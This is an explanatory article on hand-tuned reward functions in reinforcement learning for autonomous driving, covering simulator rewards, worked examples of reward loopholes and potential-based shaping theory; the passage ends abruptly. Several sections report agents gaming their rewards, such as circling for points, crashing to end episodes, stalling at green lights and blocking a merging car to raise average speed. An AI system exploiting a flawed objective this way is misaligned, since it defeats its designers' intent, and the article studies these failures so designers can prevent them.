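# Hand-tuned reward terms in reinforcement learning for driving, and written specifications as an alternative

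## What is a driving reward, and why does it gather so many terms?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total. The rule that produces these numbers is the reward function. In research on autonomous driving, the agent controls a car, nearly always a simulated one, and the reward function is usually its only source of information about what counts as good driving.

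Most driving rewards are weighted sums. Some terms add points for distance covered and speed, others subtract points for leaving the lane or hitting something, and an engineer sets the weights by hand. These rewards can produce competent drivers, but they can also produce unwanted habits, and the usual fix of adjusting a weight or adding a term causes problems of its own. Some researchers have therefore turned to specifications, which state what driving must achieve or avoid in a form that a program can check a given drive against.

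### One car on one route

Suppose a car has to drive 600 metres through a town and stop in a marked bay, in a simulator that advances in steps of a tenth of a second. At each step the agent receives the state, which here means the car's position, speed and heading and the positions of the vehicles around it. The agent picks an action, which consists of a steering angle and an amount of throttle or brake. It does this using its policy, a learned rule that is typically a neural network. The simulator then computes the next state, and the reward function returns a number.

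An episode is one attempt at the route. It terminates when the car arrives, crashes or leaves the road, after which the car can earn no more reward. Most simulators also stop an episode after a fixed number of steps. Programmers call this truncation and record it separately from termination, because the car could still have earned more.

The agent learns to maximise the return, the sum of rewards over the episode. Zhu and Zhao (2021), in *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning*, define the return after step $t$ as a sum in which later rewards count for less:

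$$G_t = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \gamma^{\,i-1}\, r_{t+i}$$

where $r$ is the reward at a step, $n$ is the number of steps still to come and $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Lower values make the agent more short-sighted. Even at $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward one minute away (600 steps) counts for $0.99^{600}$, about a quarter of one per cent of its face value. For tasks with a definite end the undiscounted sum is generally considered the correct measure, as Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, point out, yet nearly all the driving papers they examined discount anyway, because discounting helps deep networks learn.

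*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) counts proximal policy optimisation (PPO) among the standard choices. PPO learns in rounds. In each round, the car drives for a while under its current policy, and the algorithm estimates whether each action led to a better return than expected from that state. It then makes the better actions more probable, but limits the size of each change so that one unusual batch of drives doesn't ruin the policy.

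### Why "arrive safely" is hard to learn from

The most direct reward for this car would be 1 for stopping in the bay and 0 for everything else. Researchers call this a sparse reward. An untrained policy steers roughly at random and leaves the road within seconds. Every drive then has a return of zero, so the algorithm can't distinguish better drives from worse ones, and the policy doesn't improve.

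If the car does reach its destination by luck, it receives the single point of reward after some 600 actions. Braking for a pedestrian and twitching the wheel on an empty street get equal credit. Working out which actions earned a reward is called the credit assignment problem. It is severe in driving because, as Knox and colleagues observe, much of the value of a drive lies at its end, minutes or hours after the decisions that mattered.

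A penalty for crashing does not fix this and can teach the agent not to drive at all. An untrained agent crashes almost whenever it moves, so the easiest thing for it to learn is to stay parked, which scores 0 instead of −1. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that a heavy collision penalty can leave an algorithm stuck at not moving, though they think a better starting policy or a carefully designed temporary reward can get around the problem.

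Early driving agents learned from simple rewards, such as forward speed, with the episode ending at any infraction. According to *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025), this worked only on roads without other traffic, and researchers found that simple rewards gave too little supervision among moving vehicles. They responded with dense rewards, which return an informative number at every step. The best-known example is the reward for Roach, a planner that earns points for matching a desired speed, position and heading. Roach drives in CARLA, an open-source simulator of synthetic towns with configurable traffic and weather. The other common benchmark, nuPlan, replays recorded traffic from real roads. Jaeger and colleagues agree that researchers adopted dense rewards because frequent feedback makes credit assignment easier, but they dispute that a dense sum of terms is necessary.

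### What each term is for

The usual driving reward is a weighted sum, $R = \sum_i w_i r_i$, where each $r_i$ is a reward term and $w_i$ is its weight. The terms are easiest to understand as successive fixes, each covering something the others don't.

Checkpoints come first because they break the distant goal into nearer ones. For example, Gymnasium, a widely used library of practice environments for reinforcement learning, includes a small racing task called *Car Racing*. It divides the track into $N$ tiles and awards $1000/N$ points for each tile the car visits, so even a beginner that wobbles forward for two seconds gets some reward. In the current development version, a tile gives points only on the first visit. A progress term works the same way at a finer scale, rewarding every metre travelled along the route since the last step.

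The tiles give the same total reward for a fast lap and a slow one, so Car Racing also subtracts 0.1 points per frame. A lap in 732 frames scores 1000 − 73.2 = 926.8. The episode stops after 1,000 frames, so the time penalty is at most 100 points, a tenth of what the tiles are worth. A car that drives far off the track loses 100 points, and the episode ends.

Speed terms serve a related purpose and replace progress terms in tasks without a destination, such as cruising on a motorway. Neither kind of term controls where on the road the car drives, so designers add lane terms, which subtract points for distance from the lane centre or for a heading that departs from the road's direction, and a penalty for leaving the road. Comfort terms penalise hard acceleration, sharp steering and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), because a fast, well-centred car can still be uncomfortable to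 ride in. The collision term distinguishes a crash from a drive that ended early for another reason. Because it is sparse, some designers add a warning term that grows as a crash becomes imminent.

### Two documented rewards

MetaDrive is an open-source driving simulator whose default reward, in MetaDrive's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*, has three parts:

$$R = c_1 R_{\text{driving}} + c_2 R_{\text{speed}} + R_{\text{termination}}$$

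The driving term is the distance covered along the lane since the previous step, with weight $c_1 = 1$. The speed term is current speed divided by the maximum of 80 km/h, with weight $c_2 = 0.1$. At the end of the episode, a final reward replaces both terms, either +10 for arriving or −5 for leaving the road or hitting a vehicle or object.

On the 600-metre route, the driving term is worth 600 points. Without discounting and the small speed term, a car that crashes ten metres short of the bay scores 590 − 5 = 585, about 4 per cent lower than the 610 for a perfect drive. The −5 penalty is equivalent to five metres of road. Nearly all the deterrent comes from the metres that a crashed car can no longer drive, so it is strong at the start of a route and weakens as the car nears the end.

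The speed term is odd too, because it gives a slow driver the same total reward as a fast one over a completed route. At speed $v$, with steps of length $\Delta t$, a route of length $L$ takes $L/(v\,\Delta t)$ steps, and each step gives a reward of $0.1\,v/v_{\max}$. The total is therefore $0.1\,L/(v_{\max}\,\Delta t)$, which doesn't depend on $v$. Only discounting or the step limit gives the driver a reason to go faster.

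MetaDrive has an optional multiplier, off by default, that shrinks the driving term as the car strays from the lane centre. According to a comment in the code, without this multiplier the vehicle can learn to overtake but fail to keep its lane. The developers added it to address a fault they had seen or expected to see in a trained car.

For scenes built from recorded drives, MetaDrive's developers use a longer sum:

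$$R = c_1 R_{\text{driving}} + c_2 R_{\text{lateral}} + c_3 R_{\text{heading}} + c_4 R_{\text{steering}} - c_5 P_{\text{collision}} + R_{\text{termination}}$$

Penalties for distance from the recorded path (weight 0.5), pointing away from its direction (weight 1) and steering hard at high speed (weight 0.5) replace the speed term. The reward also subtracts 1 for a collision and 5 for leaving the road, and adds 5 for arrival. By default, the code raises any negative total of the driving, lateral, heading and steering terms to zero, which the developers recommend for stable training. Once the lateral, heading and steering penalties outweigh the progress made in a step, increasing them doesn't lower the reward for that step any further. The behaviour therefore depends on six weights, a clipping rule and the order in which the code applies them.

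The developers of highway-env, a lightweight library of motorway, roundabout and parking tasks, set out to avoid this. In highway-env's *Rewards*, a page of the documentation, they call the choice of a reward that yields realistic driving a challenging problem which the project does not address, and say they want a reward "as simple and straightforward as possible". They do not wish to reward a safe following distance, for example. A car that values speed and dislikes crashing should learn to keep its distance anyway, because the vehicle ahead could brake at any time. Their basic formula has two terms:

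$$R = a\,u - b\,h$$

Here $u$ is the car's speed, rescaled so that the minimum is 0 and the maximum is 1; $h$ is 1 if the car has crashed and 0 otherwise; and $a$ and $b$ are the weights.

The motorway task nonetheless has more terms, and the weights vary by scenario even though the team wanted simplicity. In highway-env's source code, the motorway weights are 0.4 for high speed (the reward rises linearly between 20 and 30 metres per second), −1 for a collision and 0.1 for driving in the rightmost lane. A fourth term, for changing lanes, has a weight of 0. In the roundabout task, the defaults are 0.2 for speed, 0 for the right lane and −0.05 for each lane change.

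The code then rescales the motorway sum from a range of −1 to 0.5 to a range of 0 to 1. The developers justify this by saying that scaling and shifting rewards leaves the best policy unchanged. For shifting, this is true only if the car cannot affect how long the episode lasts, and here a crash ends it. After rescaling, a car that keeps to 20 metres per second in the leftmost lane still earns 0.67 per step. With one decision a second and a limit of 40 seconds, it collects about 27 points out of a possible 40 simply for not crashing. This is partly deliberate, as the developers forbid negative rewards because an agent that faces only losses may learn to crash at once to end the episode.

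### The range of terms in published work

In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) sorted the terms of published driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. They found several formulas in each category, most of them designed to fix a weakness in a simpler one.

Safety is the clearest case. The simplest version subtracts a fixed amount $x$ for any collision, so a scrape while parking gets the same penalty as striking a pedestrian at speed. An alternative, $-x(v^2 + 0.5)$, penalises an impact at 10 metres per second 67 times as heavily as one at 1 metre per second. Both versions treat a near miss and a wide, careful pass alike. To distinguish them, other designers subtract points when time-to-collision, an estimate of the seconds left before impact if the vehicles carry on as they are, falls below a threshold. Abouelazm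 and colleagues favour combining such a term with a collision penalty.

Progress terms range from a single reward on arrival to a reward at every step for distance or velocity. A velocity term rewards a car even when it is driving the wrong way. Straight-line distance to the goal is misleading wherever the road bends, so the reviewers recommend distance along the route instead. They found no usable standard for comfort; the industry's standard concerns vibration in a passenger's spine. Papers penalise acceleration, jerk or steering in various combinations, and nine of those reviewed leave comfort out. Traffic-rule terms mostly cover lane keeping and speed limits. None of the papers offers a way to relax one rule when circumstances require it, as when a driver crosses a line to avoid a cyclist.

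The review's sharpest criticism is of how the terms are combined. It cites thirteen papers that simply add them up and nine that add them with hand-tuned weights. Abouelazm and colleagues object that a plain sum sets no priorities and gives safety the same weight as progress. But a plain sum does have implicit weights, because the size of each term affects how much it counts. Adding a collision penalty of 5 to a progress term in metres sets a priority between them, even if nobody intended it. Their other complaint is therefore more serious: engineers have no intuitive guide to the right balance, and the best balance may change with the manoeuvre or the kind of road.

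Later work has not reduced the number of terms. Delavari and colleagues surveyed about 100 papers that use CARLA and list sixteen kinds of term. Collision, speed control and deviation from the lane centre are among the most frequent, and there are many rarer ones, such as rewards for obeying a turn command or penalties for overlapping the pavement. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) still uses distance, speed, lane offset and a terminal reward, almost the same terms as MetaDrive. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) has terms for reaching the goal, collisions, leaving the road, speeding, time-to-collision, comfort and lane position. Each simulated driver draws several of its weights at random for each episode (the base collision penalty, for instance, falls anywhere between 0 and 3), and the policy receives the drawn values as input. One network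 thus learns a range of driving styles, though somebody still has to choose the ranges for the weights.

### Two meanings of "reward shaping"

People in the field often call all this work reward shaping, but the term also has a stricter meaning. In the strict sense, the designer first writes a true reward $R$, which measures the outcomes that matter, and then adds a shaping reward $F$, which measures how the agent behaves and exists only to guide learning. The agent trains on $R + F$, but according to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), its performance is still evaluated on $R$ alone. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024) defines the term even more narrowly. It reserves "shaping" for changes that leave the best policy unchanged and calls the creation of the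 original reward "reward engineering".

In the loose sense, reward shaping is any adjustment that makes a reward more helpful. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and Pacchiano, 2022) explains that a reward need only state the task in principle, but practitioners write more detailed ones that hint at how to do it. Most driving rewards are shaped in this sense. In MetaDrive's longer sum, arrival and collision are outcomes, while closeness to a recorded path is a hint, since following an earlier car's path is not the purpose of a journey. Steering smoothness could be either a hint about control or a measure of what passengers feel. Knox and colleagues concede that the boundary is often unclear in driving, where there is no agreed true reward.

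A designer who keeps $R$ separate from the hints can check whether a hint helped by measuring whether $R$ went up. If hints and outcomes are added into one sum, a higher return may mean that the car arrives more safely or only that it stays closer to the centre line.

In extreme cases, the second possibility becomes reward hacking, in which the agent gains high reward through behaviour the designer did not intend. Knox and colleagues dislike the term because it blames the agent for correctly optimising a flawed formula. The agent has no access to the intention behind the weights. Small changes to the weights also matter a good deal. Zhu and Zhao found that driving rewards are designed largely empirically, with little theory behind them, and that retuning their parameters can produce substantially different policies.

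## How do checkpoint, speed, road and time terms produce unwanted driving?

Each term in a driving reward can be sensible on its own, but their sum can still give the highest return to driving that nobody wanted. This section works through an invented route with round-number weights, using ordinary reward terms. *Model-free Deep Reinforcement Learning for Urban Autonomous Driving*, whose reward is among those Knox and colleagues documented, also combines a speed term, a penalty for leaving the lane and a small deduction at every step to encourage a quick arrival.

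### An invented route

An engineer wants a simulated car to drive 1,000 metres to a finish line and writes a reward with four terms:

- **Checkpoints:** 10 points for each of ten checkpoints, on the first visit only. They stand 100 metres apart, the last one at the finish.
- **Speed:** 0.1 points per second for every metre per second of speed.
- **Time:** −1 point per second.
- **Road:** −5 points for every second off the road.

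The episode ends when the car finishes or crashes, and otherwise after 300 seconds. All returns below are undiscounted.

A car that drives the route at 20 metres per second finishes in 50 seconds. It earns 100 points from checkpoints and 100 from the speed term, and loses 50 from the time term, for a return of 150. At 10 metres per second the return is 100, so the reward favours faster driving, as the engineer intended.

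Now suppose the car ignores the route and drives in circles at 20 metres per second on a large paved area by the start. After 300 seconds it has covered 6,000 metres, which earns 600 points, and has lost 300 to the time penalty. Its return is 300, twice that of the car that finished. If it instead passed nine checkpoints and then circled just short of the finish, its return would be 390. Crossing the line would add 10 points but end the net gain of one point per second.

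The speed term is at fault. Speed multiplied by time is distance, so a term that adds up speed gives the car 0.1 points for every metre it drives, in any direction and no matter how often it has covered that metre before. As with MetaDrive's default reward, the total for a completed route is the same at any speed, because the distance is the same. Only the time term rewards driving faster.

The published reward mentioned above has the same property at speeds below 5 metres per second. Every tenth of a second it adds the car's speed in metres per second, capped at 5, so below the cap the car earns 10 points per metre however slowly it drives. A collision subtracts 10 points, the same amount the car earns by driving one metre at those speeds.

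### Circling in practice

This kind of loop appeared in reinforcement learning long before deep learning was applied to driving. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent both to balance a simulated bicycle and to ride it to a goal. They gave the agent extra reward for moving towards the goal but did not penalise it for moving away. The agent rode in a loop, collecting the bonus on each approach.

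OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a motorboat racing game. Players score by hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect progress in the race. Instead of finishing the race, the agent circled in a lagoon, timing each lap to knock over three targets just after they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

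The invented route has some protection against the boat's trick, because each checkpoint gives points only once. Without that rule, a car circling a 100-metre loop through one checkpoint every five seconds would earn 10 points per lap from the checkpoint and 10 from the speed term, and lose 5 for time. That is a net gain of 15 points per lap, or 900 over sixty laps.

A better repair is to add points for each metre gained along the route and subtract the same number for each metre lost. Finishing at 20 metres per second would still return 150, while circling would return −300. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traced well-known faults of this sort to shaping rewards that lack this structure, which is called potential-based shaping. DeepMind (2020) likewise explains the boat race by treating the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best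 policy from finishing to circling.

### Crashing to stop the clock

An engineer who sees the car circling and wasting time may well raise the time penalty instead, from 1 to 3 points per second. This corrects the fault the engineer saw. Circling at 20 metres per second now loses one point per second and returns −300, while finishing at that speed returns 50.

But a policy that has only just learned to steer can't drive at 20 metres per second. If it reaches the finish at 5 metres per second, it earns 200 points for checkpoints and distance but loses 600 to the time penalty, for a total of −400. A car that crashes in the first second ends with about −3. A car has to average nearly 15 metres per second before finishing scores better than crashing at once, and no policy is close to that speed early in training. Early training therefore pushes the policy to crash into the nearest wall.

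Both faults come from the sign of the running total. If an ordinary second of driving earns points, the agent gains by prolonging the episode, and if it loses points, the agent gains by ending it. Highway-env does not allow negative rewards for this reason. In none of the five documented cases in this section does an agent crash to save points, perhaps because the fault shows up within minutes of training and designers remove it before publishing.

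A designer can also keep the time penalty and make the penalty for crashing larger than the total penalty for waiting. *Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, another of the papers Knox and colleagues documented, deducts 0.01 points every fifth of a second and 10 points for a collision. Its longest episodes last 60 seconds, so a car that waits at the junction until time runs out loses 3 points, which is always less than it would lose by crashing.

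### The price of a crash

If the engineer follows that example and adds a crash penalty of 500, crashing at once returns −503, which is worse than the beginner's −400. But a car that needs more than 234 seconds to finish still does better by crashing. Removing this incentive completely would take a penalty of about 900 points, the most a car can lose through the time term.

A larger problem concerns cars that can already drive. At a cautious 10 metres per second, the car finishes safely with a return of −100. At 20 it earns 50 if it arrives. If it crashes halfway, it has earned 100 points for checkpoints and distance, lost 75 to the clock and 500 for the crash, and ends on −475. With a probability $p$ of crashing halfway, the expected return of the fast drive is

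$$50(1-p) - 475p = 50 - 525p$$

which is higher than −100 for any $p$ below about 0.286. A car with a 28 per cent chance of crashing on each trip therefore scores better than one that never crashes. The engineer never chose that level of risk. It follows from the difference in travel time, the time weight and the crash penalty together.

To bring the acceptable risk down to 1 per cent, the crash penalty would have to be about 15,000. A parked car loses 900 points over the episode. With a penalty that large, a learner driving at 10 metres per second has a lower expected return than a parked car if it crashes halfway through more than about 5 per cent of its trips. Nearly every learner crashes more often than that early in training, so the policy settles on staying parked.

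Jaeger and colleagues deal with this by keeping the final penalty small, so that the agent doesn't lose points for starting to drive. In their reward, completing a whole route earns 100 points and a collision subtracts 1. A car that crashes after a hundredth of its route, or 10 metres of a one-kilometre route, therefore scores the same as a car that never moved. As in MetaDrive, a competent driver is deterred from crashing by losing the points for the rest of the route.

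They also point to a planner by Lu and colleagues that was trained with penalties for collisions and leaving the road, but no reward for progress. In traffic that reacts to the car, standing still would be the best policy under that reward. The planner still learned to drive because it also trained by imitating recorded drivers, and because the surrounding cars replayed recorded paths and would hit a stationary vehicle.

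### A shortcut across the grass

The car on the invented route now reaches the finish, but slowly, so the engineer doubles the time penalty to 6 points per second. Between two checkpoints, the road makes a horseshoe bend 90 metres long, with only 30 metres of grass between its ends. A car that cuts across at 20 metres per second drives 60 metres less, so it loses 6 points from the speed term. It loses another 7.5 points for spending 1.5 seconds off the road. But it also saves 3 seconds, which avoids 18 points of time penalty, so it scores 4.5 points more than it would by following the road.

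With a time weight of 3 points per second, the 3 seconds saved are worth 9 points, and the shortcut loses 4.5 points overall. With a weight of 6, they are worth 18 points, and the shortcut gains 4.5. The road penalty is 5 points per second in both cases, but it deters the shortcut only while the time weight is below 4.5.

Knox and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison when a trained agent does something undesirable. They suggest estimating the return of the actual drive and the return of the same drive changed as little as possible to remove the behaviour. If the actual drive has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole.

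The grass is not the only thing that changed. These are the returns under each version of the reward:

| Behaviour | Time −1 | Time −3 | Time −3, crash −500 | Time −6, crash −500 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Finish at 20 m/s | 150 | 50 | 50 | −100 |
| Finish at 10 m/s | 100 | −100 | −100 | −400 |
| Finish at 5 m/s | 0 | −400 | −400 | −1,000 |
| Circle at 20 m/s for 300 s | 300 | −300 | −300 | −1,200 |
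| Stay parked for 300 s | −300 | −900 | −900 | −1,800 |
| Crash after about one second | −1 | −3 | −503 | −506 |

In the last column, the beginner who finishes at 5 metres per second again scores far lower than one who crashes at once, so the new time weight has cancelled the effect of the crash penalty. Driving at 20 metres per second now also has a higher expected return than driving safely at 10, unless the chance of crashing halfway exceeds 67 per cent.

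### The racing car that kept to the middle

Designers face the same trade-off between terms in practice. In *End-to-End Race Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Jaritz, de Charette and colleagues trained an agent to drive in the rally game World Rally Championship 6 using the camera picture and the car's speed. They began with a reward from earlier work, based on the speed $v$ and the angle $\alpha$ between the car's heading and the road. This reward didn't stop the car from sliding along the guard rail, because the rail runs parallel to the road and a car scraping along it still points in the right direction.

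The team added a penalty for the distance $d$ from the middle of the road:

$$R = v(\cos\alpha - d)$$

In a comparison on one track, collisions fell from 9.2 to 2.3 per kilometre, and average speed fell from 106.3 to 91.4 km/h. That is a good trade-off for most purposes, but the car also tried to stay in the middle of the track rather than take corners on the inside, which is undesirable in racing.

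This happens because, under the formula, a car pointing straight along the road earns $v(1-d)$, so at $d = 0.3$ it would have to go 43 per cent faster than in the middle to earn points at the same rate. Discounting probably makes this worse, because much of the benefit of a good line through a corner comes on the straight that follows. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 30 steps per second, a reward ten seconds away counts for about 5 per cent of its value. Jaritz and colleagues also attribute the behaviour to their network's lack of anticipation.

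They also tried penalising distance only when the car is off the road, which leaves it free to choose its line. This reduced the number of hits compared with the original reward, but it was the weakest of their three distance-based designs. They suspect that a penalty that is constant across the road gives the learning algorithm too little guidance. If so, the on-road penalty that spoils the racing line also helps make the task learnable.

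This is a mild form of reward hacking. Knox and colleagues count it as a loophole and report no blatantly catastrophic ones in the driving papers they reviewed. They think researchers probably found catastrophic loopholes in early training runs and removed them by tuning the reward. If so, their absence from the literature is little guide to how often they arise.

### Waiting at a green light

In 2025, Jaeger and colleagues reported retraining the Roach planner in CARLA with its original reward for matching a desired speed, position and heading. Some policies learned to stop at traffic lights and stay there after the light turned green.

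An earlier CARLA reward on which Roach's is modelled, by Toromanoff and colleagues, makes the arithmetic visible. Its speed term, as Knox and colleagues set it out, is

$$r_{\text{speed}} = 1 - \frac{|s_{\text{desired}} - s|}{40}$$

where $s$ is the car's speed in km/h and 40 is the highest desired speed. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car earns 1 point per step, the maximum. A car driving at exactly the desired speed earns the same, but it also loses points whenever it strays from its path or points slightly wrong, and it may hit something. Standing still at a red light takes no skill and carries little risk.

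When the light turns green, the desired speed rises and the waiting car's reward drops. But lights in CARLA are often red for a long time and green only briefly. A car that sits through the green phase loses a few seconds of reward, then earns the maximum again once the light turns red. As on the invented route, the agent gains by prolonging a situation that gives it reward every second, here by staying still.

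Jaeger and colleagues show a car coming to a complete stop at a green light early in training, after about 2 million simulator steps. This behaviour later disappeared in many training runs, but the finished policies still drove more slowly than usual towards green lights. In one case the car slowed from 4 to 3 metres per second as it neared the light, then sped up to 5 once past it. The researchers presume that it was trying to catch the light's next red phase. The complete stop is stronger evidence, because a car might slow down before a junction for other reasons.

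They address this by making the total reward finite. In their design, the car earns points only for completing its route and can earn the points for each stretch only once, so waiting at a light adds nothing.

### Stopping one car to speed up the rest

The agents so far each controlled a single vehicle, but speed becomes misleading in another way when it is averaged over many. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) simulated a motorway with a slip road, where some cars followed a model of human driving and a policy trained with PPO controlled the acceleration of others. The true reward measured commuting time and how much the cars accelerated, but they trained the policy on a substitute that replaced commuting time with the average speed of the traffic.

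Rewarding average speed can increase average commuting time, although the two measures seem interchangeable. Small neural networks learned to merge, slightly slowing the cars on the main road. Larger networks stopped the merging cars on the slip road and kept them there. This raised average speed, because the many cars on the main road no longer had to make room. Average commuting time also rose, because the people on the slip road never reached their destinations. With twenty cars on the main road, for instance, a stopped car lowers average speed by about as much as slowing each of the others by 5 per cent. If merging would slow them by more than that, stopping scores better.

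The experiment was part of a wider test of nine deliberately flawed rewards across four simulated tasks: traffic, epidemic policy, blood glucose control and an Atari game. The researchers trained agents of different sizes on the flawed rewards and scored them on the true ones. In five cases, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable. In four of those five, it fell abruptly at a particular network size, as the agent switched to a different way of behaving. Three of these four abrupt shifts were in traffic, including one that came from giving too little weight to a penalty for lane changes and another from measuring speed only near the merge.

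The precision of the policy's actions mattered as well as network size. In the traffic task, the team rounded the policy's acceleration commands to coarser or finer steps. Agents with finer control earned about the same flawed reward but a lower true reward.

These shifts are hard to predict. Pan and colleagues found that the flawed and true rewards were strongly positively correlated in most cases, even where the agent exploited the difference between them. They also tested three automatic detectors, which compare a policy's actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy. On the blocked merge, the detectors scored 53, 55 and 71 per cent, where guessing would score 50.

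More capable agents don't always do worse. Four of the nine flawed rewards did no harm, including a traffic reward that gave too little weight to acceleration. In the Atari game, agents with larger networks flew better and also scored higher on the true measure. In CARLA, many policies stopped waiting at traffic lights after further training, because driving on earned more under Roach's reward once the car could do it well. On the slip road, a larger network had no better option to find, because stopping the car produced the highest average speed.

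## When can a shaping term be added without changing the best policy?

In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell showed that one kind of hint can never change which policy is best. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which gives every state a number, usually a higher one the closer the state is to the goal. Each time the agent moves from a state $s$ to a next state $s'$, it receives an extra reward

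$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor used in training. According to the theorem, as Bahrpeyma sets it out, the best policies under $R + F$ are exactly the best policies under the true reward $R$. This holds for any fixed Φ, including a badly chosen one.

### Why the ranking stays the same

The proof rests on a cancellation. Over the first two steps of a drive, the discounted shaping rewards are

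$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big]$$

The first bracket adds $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and the second subtracts it. The same happens at every later state. Writing $F_k$ for the shaping reward at step $k$, only the two ends of the drive remain after $T$ steps:

$$F_1 + \gamma F_2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}F_T = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

$\Phi(s_0)$ depends only on where the car starts, so the car's actions cannot affect it. In a task that never ends, the other term shrinks to zero as $T$ grows, if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. In a task that ends, the designer removes that term by setting the potential to zero in the final state. Shaping then adds the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$, to the return of every drive from the same start, so a policy that was better than another remains better by the same margin. The cancellation holds for each drive separately,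 so it also applies to agents that see only part of their surroundings, as Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) point out in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any shaping term that is not a difference of potentials changes the best policy in some environment. Without discounting, the reason is that such a term must give different total bonuses on two paths between the same states. Someone can then devise a task in which the path with the lower bonus is better, but by less than the difference in bonuses. Other shaping terms can still be safe in particular tasks. Bahrpeyma describes several wider families that are safe under extra assumptions, including one in which the agent loses every bonus again before the episode ends.

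### The end of the route

On the same 1,000-metre route, Φ could be −0.1 times the number of metres left, which makes it −100 at the start and 0 at the finish. Without discounting, the car then earns 0.1 points for each metre it moves toward the finish and loses 0.1 for each metre it moves away. Driving in a closed loop therefore adds zero in total, and driving from start to finish adds 100.

A car that crashes halfway has already earned 50 points. If the designer sets the potential to zero at every episode end, the crash raises the potential from −50 to 0 and adds another 50 points. The crashed car and the successful one therefore both collect 100 points from shaping and differ only in their true reward. The theorem requires this. If the potential stays at −50 after the crash, the car collects only 50, and the shaping has changed the objective as if the designer had added a crash penalty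 of 50 points. MetaDrive's progress term deters crashes in this way, so it is part of the objective.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which a leftover potential misleads an agent choosing between two final states. The first has a true reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while the second has a true reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the first is worth $1000\gamma$ and the second $100 + 10\gamma$, so the agent would pick the first, despite its lower true reward, whenever $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.1. Grześ had earlier proposed omitting the shaping reward on the last step, but this doesn't help, because it leaves over the potential of the state before that step. With that change, the crashed car in the route example would still end up with 50 points.

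Researchers disagree about what the potential should be when an episode stops at a time limit. Grześ sets it to zero there too, as do Müller and Kudenko (2025) in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. With a potential of zero, a car that stays parked until time runs out collects 100 points on the last step. Khabibullaev and Dandekar keep the potential because the task has not ended. The right choice depends on the learning algorithm. If the algorithm treats the time limit as the end of the task, the potential has to be zero. If it adds an estimate of the reward still to come, the cancellation continues past the limit and the potential should be kept.

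### A reward for standing still

Discounting makes the formula look wrong. Suppose the car is parked at the start, where Φ = −100, and γ = 0.99. It receives

$$0.99 \times (-100) - (-100) = +1$$

at every step for doing nothing. Reversing by 2 metres also pays, about 0.80 points, while driving forward by 2 metres pays about 1.20.

The theorem still holds because lower rewards later offset any extra reward the car gets now. Moving 2 metres forward brings the car to Φ = −99.8, where standing still gives 0.998 points per step instead of 1. The loss of 0.002 on every later step, discounted and added up, exactly cancels the extra 0.198 points from moving. A car that stays parked forever collects $1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots = 100$ points, the same discounted total as one that finishes.

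At ten steps per second, a car parked for 300 seconds collects an undiscounted total of about 3,000 points of shaping reward, while a car that finishes in 50 seconds collects about 350. Engineers commonly plot raw episode totals, which could easily lead them to conclude that parking is the better policy.

Dropping γ from the formula removes the bonus for standing still, but then the terms no longer cancel for an agent that discounts future rewards. If a car drives 100 metres forward in five seconds and 100 metres back in the next five, it gains 7.9 discounted points on the way out and loses only 4.8 on the way back, because the loss comes later.

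### A first guess about each state

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) explains how potential-based shaping affects Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of Q-values. Each Q-value estimates the future reward from taking a given action in a given state, and the algorithm updates the table after every step.

Wiewiora compared two learners. One starts with ordinary Q-value estimates and receives the shaping reward. The other receives no shaping reward but starts with Φ(s) added to every estimate for state $s$. Given the same experience, both make identical corrections, because the shaped learner gets $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ as part of its reward and the other gets the same quantity from the difference between its starting estimates. Their estimates therefore always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. As a result,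 the two behave identically under any rule that chooses actions by comparing Q-values within a state, as nearly all common rules do.

Distance-based shaping is thus like starting the learner with an estimate that being halfway along the route is worth 50 points more than being at the start. Experience gradually corrects the estimate, so even a bad one doesn't change the final policy if the algorithm is certain to converge. But a bad estimate can make learning very slow. Wiewiora notes that estimates that start too low can make the agent explore for an exponentially long time before it first reaches a goal.

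### What happens in finite training

The theorem concerns the best policy, which a real training run may never reach. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) states that a bad potential can make learning arbitrarily slow.

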